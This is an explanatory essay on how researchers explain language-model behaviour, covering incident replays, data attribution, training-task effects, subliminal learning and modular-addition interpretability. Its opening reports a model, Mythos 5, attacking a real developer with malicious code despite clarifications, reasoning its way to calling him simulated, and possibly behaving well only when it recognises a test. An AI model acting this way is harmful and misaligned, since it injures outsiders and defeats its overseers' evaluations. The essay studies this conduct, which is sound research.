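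With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and even with 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

The replays separated two influences that the original record could not. Evidence that the developer was real had no visible effect on whether Mythos 5 attacked, while an explicit instruction had a large effect. If a lack of evidence had caused the attack, the clarifications should have stopped it.

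The model's belief may still have mattered, because the researchers could control the evidence but not what the model believed. In the runs with 16 clarifications, they also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, and it became more likely to answer that the developer was simulated as the task went on. It may therefore have started with the right answer and reasoned its way to a false one that allowed it to continue.

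Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. The model often argued that the developer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Another common argument was that responsible test designers would never require an attack on a real person. This assumes that the attack was part of the test, which the model needed to show.

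Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found was for the conclusion that the developer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, since the developer was real and there were good arguments for saying so. A more persuasive sign of bias is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably does not explain them.

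In September, Anthropic found two recurring problems in a review of other incidents: biased reasoning about whether the model was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. Both seem relevant to the replays. Depending on the model, 43% to 89% of the runs with an attack contained no explicit reasoning about real-world harm, which looks more like recklessness than biased reasoning.

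The incident also had causes specific to one run. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, then concluded that the target system obtained software from GitHub. This sequence helps explain why it looked for a project to attack in that run, but not why Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in such a situation when another model would stop.

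Järviniemi and colleagues studied the tendency with 100 simulated security challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. The table gives the share of runs in which each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
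| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 behaved equally well by this measure, but apparently for different reasons. If someone removed the practical barriers, GPT-5.5 might begin to attack while Opus 5.5 continued to refuse. This prediction depends on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what stopped them. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

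It is also unclear why Anthropic's newer models attack less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Researchers could try to suppress this recognition, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the attacks returned, recognising the test had probably been preventing them, whereas better training would be the more likely explanation if they stayed rare.

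### Many chains of thought from one prompt

Counting how many replays end in an attack ignores most of the reasoning in them, but reading each one separately makes it hard to see where they diverge. Some researchers have tried a method between the two, in which they ran a model 1,000 times on the same prompt and split each chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, into short pieces. They then merged pieces with the same meaning, such as "1+2=3" and "2+1=3". Each merged group becomes a point on a graph, and each chain of thought becomes a path through the graph. On six test prompts, this reduced chains averaging 316 tokens to about 33 steps.

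The result depends on how freely the researchers merge pieces. Their first version joined any two that were sufficiently similar, so a series of small differences could put unrelated statements in the same group. They fixed this by requiring each piece to resemble every other member of its group. They also tried a coarser graph of whole strategies, such as solving a quadratic equation by factoring or with the formula.

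To check whether the merged steps were meaningful, the researchers took the beginning of a chain and had the model finish it 150 times. They then used the 20 chains with the most similar paths to predict the share of those 150 answers that were correct. The predictions were better than those from the same procedure without merging, and about as good as those of Gemini 3 Pro when it was given 20 of the chains to read. None of the methods was very accurate, even compared with always predicting 50%.

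The graph can show that certain steps usually come before a wrong answer, but not that they cause it. To test a step, researchers can insert or replace it and have the model generate the rest of the run many times. In the replays with an explicit instruction not to attack, for example, they could look for a step that appeared in the 3 runs that continued but not in the 22 that stopped. If inserting that step made further runs continue, the step would help explain why Mythos 5 sometimes disregarded the instruction in this scenario. Researchers would need separate tests to find out whether it mattered in other scenarios.

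## Explaining behaviour by how the model was trained

Replaying Mythos 5's attack helped researchers find out what would stop it, but not how training had produced a model that attacks outsiders. Biologists make a similar distinction. In 1961, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr contrasted proximate causes, which operate within an animal's lifetime, with ultimate causes, which lie in the evolution of its species. Suppose a female bird chooses the male with the most vigorous song. The proximate cause might be that the song raises her hormone levels. The ultimate cause might be that females with this preference had healthier offspring, so the preference spread. Both explanations can be true, because evolution would have produced the hormonal response.

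The proximate cause of a language model's answer is the computation that produces it from the prompt, and the ultimate cause is the training that set the weights. The comparison with evolution is loose, since natural selection acts on a varied population while training adjusts a single network. But it helps explain why even a complete trace of a computation can leave someone unsatisfied. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, for example, its activations suggested what it had inferred about the user, but it made that inference because of faulty training data.

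An explanation based on training can be as fine-grained as a list of documents or as coarse as a statement of what next-word prediction rewards. Researchers have developed separate methods for each kind.

### Which documents moved this output?

The most direct way to find out whether a document affected an output is to remove it and train the model again. Checking every document like this would take one training run per document, so researchers estimate the results with influence functions, a method from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, which can be written as

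influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the output to be explained. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability, and ∇L gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how those slopes change as the weights change, averaged over the training data. The formula estimates how the weights would shift without z, and then how that shift would affect the loss on q. A positive score means z made q more probable.

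Suppose a model has a single weight, the slopes are 2 for q and 3 for z, and the curvature H is 6. The influence is 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of removing z, so with 1,000 examples the loss on q would rise by about 0.001. If the curvature were 12, the effect would be half as large, because the other examples would keep the weight closer to its original value.

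A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which nobody can compute in full. The simplest approximation ignores curvature and compares only the slopes, while K-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer with much smaller matrices. Researchers often compress the slopes as well. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where any change to the weights would increase the loss, but training usually stops before that for language models. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates, so it may no longer predict the effect of removing an example.

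In 2023, Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, and they judged the results largely by reading the top-ranked examples. Researchers now also check influence estimates by retraining models. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tests MAGIC, which computes influence exactly by differentiating through the training run. For small models fine-tuned on 2,048 stories, MAGIC's predictions of what would happen without a random 1% or 5% of the stories scored above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library, compares four attribution methods using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 and reports accuracies similar to published ones where these exist. These tests cover only fine-tuning of small models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which influence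 estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pre-training. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical construction, and trained again. For example, the model trained on the full data preferred "I'm not playing anymore" to "I'm playing anymore", and made the right choice in 86% of such pairs. The model trained without the relevant sentences was right in 54%, close to guessing. They then checked whether influence functions would have picked out the removed sentences.

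They ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one, which makes the question contrastive in Lewis's sense. With the best method, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction being tested for phrases such as "there are few". For "The boy hurt himself", the figure was only 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%. Many of the other sentences were still relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

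Facts were harder to trace. When the researchers removed sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, accuracy on 3,221 facts from Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. On average, 66% of the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest mentioned just one half. A model may therefore answer "Paris" partly because Paris is a common answer, which no sentence stating the fact would explain.

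Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by teaching Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so that they knew which documents were responsible. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when only one taught each fact, but it found less than 10% of the relevant documents when fifty did. Yu and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to the usual practice of averaging over a whole document, although only a few tokens state the fact. The usual loss also multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so at p = 0.99 the tokens that teach the fact count for a hundredth of what they otherwise would. Correcting both problems added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of relevant documents found.

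Better scores do not solve the problem of redundancy, because the formula estimates the effect of removing one document. If fifty documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, just as switching off one of two units that copy the same input changes nothing. A better explanation of why the model learned the fact is then that it was common in the training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024), whom Sindlinger and colleagues cite, found that a model still learned the construction in "a beautiful five days" from related constructions, even after they removed all phrases like it from the training text.

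*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is to explain a model's behaviour, because the documents that influenced the model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. A list of documents ranked by influence can provide an explanation if someone identifies what the top documents have in common.

### What predicting text rewards

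A much coarser approach explains behaviour by the training task rather than by individual documents. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) noted that language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of internet text, whatever people later use them for. They compared the possible consequences to human back pain, which is partly due to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. They predicted that models would do worse when the right answer was improbable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

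Their argument uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. The second factor matters only when the model is uncertain which output fits. Suppose the model is decoding a message and "code" fits the letters four times as well as "come", but "come" is 20 times as common in that kind of sentence. The model then favours the wrong word, "come", by 20 to 4.

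One of the tests used rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same for every sentence, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences and only 13% of sentences with their words in an improbable order. It also tended to replace unlikely words with likely ones, turning "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own".

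McCoy and colleagues also compared common and rare versions of the same task.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Other version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | Similar formula with no special use | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
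| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order (about as common) | 80% |

The last two rows are the most informative. GPT-4 did not have the same trouble with descending numbers as with reverse alphabetical order, so the difficulty of sorting backwards can't by itself explain the errors. A large collection of web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order about equally often. The differences in accuracy follow these frequencies.

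Reasoning models let researchers see how behaviour changes when the training task changes. OpenAI trained o1, an early reasoning model, with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. Most of the differences between common and rare tasks disappeared. o1 formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, though it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. When the sorting task was made harder, accuracy again differed between its common and rare versions.

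These results suggest that both kinds of training affected o1's behaviour, as McCoy and colleagues would expect. They are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, since o1 probably differed from GPT-4 in other ways that OpenAI has not published. Because o1 dates from 2024, its accuracy is also a poor guide to current models' abilities.

If the task of predicting text largely determines how models behave, the choice of architecture should make little difference. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this on 1,418 snapshots of models during training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights and had learned from one of two text collections. Some were transformers, and others used two different architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The researchers recorded the probability that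 each snapshot gave to over 110,000 words in sentences absent from the training data. They then tried to predict these probabilities from three simple measures:

- how frequent the word is
- how often it follows the four words before it (its 5-gram probability)
- how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words

At their best, the three measures accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the log probabilities, depending on the model. This peak came early in training, when predictions mostly followed word frequency. The fit declined as the models began to rely more on longer sequences of words, but after roughly the first hundred steps the measures always accounted for at least half of the variation. All the models went through the same phases, although at different times.

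For part of the study, Michaelov and colleagues trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order. After the first 80 steps, the models' predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. With the task and text fixed, changing the architecture made little difference to the predictions, which is close to what Woodward calls conditional irrelevance.

The 98% fit doesn't show that the network calculates these measures, because any system that predicts text well will give high probabilities to words that often follow the preceding ones. The fit also declined most in the largest models, while they were getting better at other tasks. The three measures therefore explain least about the abilities that make large models useful.

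### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a behaviour, which they called subliminal learning, that no one would expect from the content of the training examples or the general task of predicting text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any response that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student is then more likely than before to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

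The transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests between two different models, OLMo and Qwen. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. With Qwen as the teacher and OLMo as the student, the rate went from 1.5% to 1.7%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an ability. Training on a teacher's answers to general instructions passed on its skill at counting letters, but only when the student shared its base model.

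Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the teacher's weights in a direction that affects both its favourite animal and, very slightly, its choice of numbers. A student with the same starting weights can learn to imitate the numbers by shifting its weights in a similar direction, which also changes its favourite animal. In a network with different starting weights, the changes that reproduce the numbers need not affect its favourite animal.

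This account suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary, but later experiments found that it was not. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied one factor at a time in small Pythia models. They counted how many students showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in a control group trained on numbers generated by an unmodified model.

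| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the smallest of these effects was larger than chance would explain. Some transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, so sharing a starting point greatly strengthened the effect in this experiment but wasn't required. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its chosen numbers, pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage.

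The training examples are lists of numbers, and none mentions an animal. The same lists can strongly affect one model and hardly affect another, so part of the cause lies in how the examples relate to the student's weights. The signal can also belong to the collection as a whole. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. No single list contains those frequencies. The replacement preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so more of the signal in OLMo probably depended on how the numbers were arranged.

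An influence function might still give the right lists high scores, because it uses the model's own gradients. But a ranking of number lists would not show how they relate to cats. Researchers need the control group to find that out. They can sometimes also examine the student's weights instead of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified acquired traits from the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights.

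Nief and colleagues' study shows why a training explanation may need a proximate one as well. Training on lists of numbers explains where their student models' preferences for certain animals came from, but not why those preferences depend on a message in the prompt. The students learned through LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. During fine-tuning, every prompt began with a standard message telling the model that it was Qwen. When the researchers removed this message, mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. For cats and eagles, applying the addition only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect.

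Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

### Are these stories fitted afterwards?

In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues for inventing plausible stories about the purpose for which each trait of an animal had evolved. Explanations of a language model's behaviour by its training are open to the same objection. If GPT-4 had been better at decoding improbable sentences than probable ones, someone could have explained the result by saying that training rewards attention to surprising words. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the cipher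 study, acknowledges that such explanations can be incomplete or misleading.

Predictions that could have failed, such as the one comparing sorting words with sorting numbers, provide some protection. Researchers have a better option, which is to rerun training with one factor changed. Biologists can seldom do this with evolution. Such a change is an intervention in Woodward's sense, on a cause that operates before the model is finished. Sindlinger and colleagues changed the sentences in the training data, Tang and colleagues changed the starting weights, and Michaelov and colleagues changed the architecture. Researchers studying emergent misalignment made the same kind of change when they gave an innocent reason for the flawed code.

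It can be difficult to change only one factor. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences about Warsaw, the model sometimes became better at naming the Czech capital, because Warsaw no longer competed with Prague. Tang and colleagues had to train their own models after discovering that a published set, supposedly trained from different starting weights, had not used different ones. Two runs can also differ because of random choices during training, and Sindlinger and colleagues had the resources for only one run per condition.

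Researchers could test the cipher result directly by training two models on text that differs only in how often a rare cipher appears, then checking whether the model that saw it more often decodes it better. Repeating pre-training for a leading model would be far too expensive, so they would have to use smaller models and assume that the result carries over to larger ones. Fine-tuning is much cheaper to repeat, so explanations based on the last stages of training are easier to test than those based on the first.

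## Networks that behave alike but compute differently

Michaelov and colleagues found that language models with different architectures made very similar predictions after training on the same text. The models may still have computed those predictions differently, but nobody understands such models well enough to check. Researchers can check in much smaller networks that learn a single mathematical task. Once trained, these networks all give the right answers, so they can differ only in how they compute those answers.

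The best-studied task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock (8 + 7 = 3 modulo 12).

### Adding by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised these first and only much later began to answer the other pairs correctly, a pattern called grokking.

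The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a modulus n and a frequency k, it represents the number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 360° × k/n. The frequency is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to n − 1 go round the circle. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles using two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

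sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

For 8 + 7 modulo 12 at a frequency of 1, each step is 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 7 is at 210°, with coordinates (−0.87, −0.5). The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, the position of 3. The answer 3 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

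The right answer leads by only 0.13 here, and with a modulus of 113 it would lead by about 0.0015. Using several frequencies increases the lead, because each frequency puts different numbers next to each other. At a frequency of 5, each step is 150°, so 4 is far from 3 and scores −0.87. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the right answer scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1.

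Nanda and colleagues' network used five of the 56 possible frequencies. Removing any of the five from its output scores made it perform much worse, while removing everything else improved its performance.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and argued that some networks use a different one, which they called the pizza. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The researchers therefore also trained transformers with attention fixed to give every token the same weight. These networks seemed to use the pizza method.

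A pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint of 8 and 7 is (−0.68, −0.68), at an angle of 225°. Doubling this angle gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, the position of 3. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45°, on the other side of the centre, but doubling 45° also gives 90°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the sums divide the disc into slices. The doubling needs no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ordinary neurons can compute absolute values.

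The pizza method works badly for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For example, 5 and 10 also add up to 3, but their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices meet. The scores at one frequency are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both pairs, while the pizza gives it 0.97 for 8 + 7 and only 0.26 for 5 + 10. Other frequencies can compensate, since numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another.

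Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. The table shows results for one network of each kind, with a modulus of 59.

| Test | Expected for a clock | Expected for a pizza | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance: how little the right answer's score depends on a − b, from 0 to 1 | High | Low | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetricity: how similarly the two inputs affect a score, up to 100% | Low | High | 33% | 99% |
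| Accuracy when researchers keep only three circles | Same for every a − b | Lower for some values of a − b | 100% | 91% |

They then trained transformers with mixtures of ordinary and fixed attention. Clocks became more common as the share of ordinary attention increased, and wider networks needed a larger share for clocks to dominate. All these networks had perfect accuracy on the test pairs, so the architecture affected their method but not their answers.

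The comparison covers only some of the networks. About 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles, while others arranged them along lines or more complicated three-dimensional curves. Plotting sine waves of different frequencies against one another produces similar curves, so some of these networks may use a related method.

### Approximate remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all carry out one algorithm. They based it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which can break some modular sums into smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so each number from 0 to 90 has its own pair of remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If a sum modulo 91 has remainders 3 and 10, it must be 10.

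Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a factor of the modulus form a set called a coset. A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors except 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets. With a modulus of 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to all multiples of 6. With a modulus of 67, these multiples no longer fall on the same point of the neuron's circle, but 0, 6 and 12 are still close together, so the neuron responds to them almost equally. Each frequency gives high scores to a different set of roughly equivalent answers, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency.

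This description omits how a network combines the two inputs, which is where clocks and pizzas differ. It still leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that m frequencies chosen at random are enough if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here δ is the required lead of the right answer, as a fraction of its score, and ρ is the required probability of success. For a lead of 10% with a probability of at least one half, a modulus of 59 requires 4 frequencies, and a modulus 100 times as large requires 8.

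The researchers then trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention on moduli spanning several orders of magnitude. In all three, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus. Nanda and colleagues' list of five frequencies for a modulus of 113 was not enough to predict how many a network would use for a modulus of 5,900.

The prediction doesn't cover every architecture. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs use about n/2 frequencies. Adding a layer or learned representations reduces the number sharply, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

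The prediction also does not cover which frequencies a network will use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks in which frequencies compete within each neuron, and the neuron's initial weights determine which one wins. An explanation of why one network uses frequency 14 rather than 15 therefore has to include that network's particular history, even though many histories lead to about the same number of frequencies.

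### Comparing whole representations

The clock and the pizza are different algorithms on paper, but trained networks might not differ in the same way. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared whole groups of neurons instead of individual ones. In the first layer, they modelled the total input to each neuron as a wave in a plus a wave in b:

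cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

The shifts φ₁ and φ₂ determine where the waves peak. If each neuron's two shifts are equal, the inputs to all neurons with the same frequency depend on only two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the pizza method, so the possible inputs form a disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the inputs depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately, and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the single circle expected of a clock at this stage.

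When the researchers examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues released, they found a disc much like the one in a pizza network. They also trained 703 networks of each of four kinds and measured where each neuron was most active. By this measure, the ordinary and fixed-attention transformers were at least five times as similar to each other as either was to a network that received the two inputs separately and formed a torus.

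Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that both kinds of transformer use the same algorithm, but their own measurements suggest a more qualified conclusion. Zhong and colleagues' tests still separated the two kinds on average, although neither test could classify every network. Gradient symmetricity separated them more clearly than distance irrelevance did. Some neurons in transformers with ordinary attention also responded directly to a + b, which the multiplication in attention makes possible. These networks therefore seem to work mostly like pizzas, with a small contribution from multiplication.

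Whether ordinary and fixed-attention transformers do the same thing depends on what one compares:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answers | The same |
| How the number of frequencies grows with the modulus | The same |
| Shape of a group's inputs in the first layer | Nearly the same, usually a disc |
| Effect of each input on the scores | Different on average |
| Particular frequencies | Can differ even between two networks of the same kind |

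The pizza method can also be described at more than one level of detail. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by trying every input, but did not explain how the neurons perform it. Two pizza networks could double the angle in different ways and still match Zhong and colleagues' description.

### Combining permutations

Addition modulo n is a group operation, a rule for combining two members of a set that satisfies a few conditions. Another is combining permutations, or reorderings. Five objects have 120 permutations, and carrying out any two in a row gives the same result as one of the 120. The order matters, unlike in addition.

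In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn a matrix for each permutation, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. This generalises the clock, since rotating a point on a circle is also multiplication by a matrix. Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices. The researchers found that 50 networks differing only in their random starting point used different sets, and different numbers of them. They concluded that networks share a family of methods, which they called weak universality, but do not all learn the same components, which would be strong universality.

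In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in one trivial case. They argued that each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a particular coset, such as the permutations that send the first object to fifth place. Each input contributes a number to the neuron, and the two numbers cancel if and only if the answer is in that coset. The network can identify the answer by combining enough of these tests.

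Much of the earlier evidence fits both explanations. The networks' scores follow the pattern that comparing matrices would produce, but counting the cosets that two permutations share produces a similar pattern. Stander and colleagues therefore looked for interventions that would distinguish the explanations. The neurons normally output 0 when their total input is negative. When the researchers made them output its absolute value instead, the networks' loss fell. The coset explanation accounts for this, because a neuron then responds whenever its inputs don't cancel, but the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect it.

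In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that connects the two accounts. The networks' weights contain small sets of vectors, and the matrices from the first account rearrange the vectors within each set. For permutations of four objects, one such set forms the corners of a tetrahedron, and each matrix moves the corners onto one another. The same weights can so be described with matrices or with permutations of a few points. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) accepts this as a unification and extends the analysis to longer sequences. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses mathematically how training produces such structure in any finite group.

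### Can a loose enough description unify anything?

A table of right answers describes every network that performs a task correctly. Almost any algorithm for the task does too, if the maps between algorithm and network are unrestricted. A search for an account that the networks share could therefore succeed just by leaving out how they differ.

This objection applies to part of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' account. They suggest that all their networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle. But a torus represents two angles and a circle represents one, so this map is just modular addition expressed in geometry. Any network that represents numbers as angles and adds correctly would fit this description. Their finding about discs is more informative because it could have been false, and it rules out the circle that researchers had expected in clock networks.

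The approximate remainder account also became looser in response to evidence. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use exact cosets, but they broadened the definition after finding that networks often used only one frequency that divided the modulus, alongside others that did not. The successful prediction about the number of frequencies is good evidence that the new account is not empty.

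The prediction doesn't support every part of the account equally. The proof assumes that a network adds cosine waves at randomly chosen frequencies, and it never uses cosets or remainders. The prediction's success is therefore evidence for a description that Nanda and colleagues would also accept. With a modulus of 66, all the architectures tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, which is better evidence for the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem. But the researchers had noticed a similar tendency before they formulated the broader account, so this was not a wholly new prediction.

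Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by measuring how much work it saves in checking a network's accuracy. They used it to build an idealised version of each network, then calculated how far the real network could depart from it. This calculation can guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. For permutations of five objects, it was three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The researchers could not obtain useful guarantees from the earlier explanations alone. A table of answers would save no work, since someone would have to check each entry against the network. The explanation may still be correct for the other 55% of networks, but the weaker guarantees leave its accuracy there less certain.

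A new description can also reveal a similarity that an unsuitable one had hidden. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use nearly all frequencies, unlike networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few remain if each number is first replaced by its discrete logarithm, the exponent to which a fixed number must be raised to produce it. Modulo 7, for instance, with 3 as the fixed number, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, which the network does with a clock. This change of coordinates comes from arithmetic and was not fitted to the network, so it cannot have supplied the answer the way an unrestricted map can.

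### From small networks to language models

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers shown in pictures also uses waves and trigonometric identities. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for sums that end in a particular digit. These features resemble modular addition, since a last digit is a remainder modulo 10, but the resemblance does not show that Haiku adds with circles or approximate cosets.

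Stander and colleagues list several advantages they had over anyone studying a language model. They could test every possible input, the network was small, and mathematicians had already worked out the structure of the task. Even so, two teams studying the same kind of network reached different conclusions. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse a network that solves one task with one circuit, whereas larger models use many circuits for harder tasks.

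The small networks are more useful for showing that networks can agree without using the same method. Every network that learns modular addition must answer 3 to 8 + 7 modulo 12, whatever its method, so the task alone explains their agreement. But a request to name a tree has hundreds of correct answers, so correctness cannot explain why separately trained language models choose "oak".

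## Why language models agree with one another

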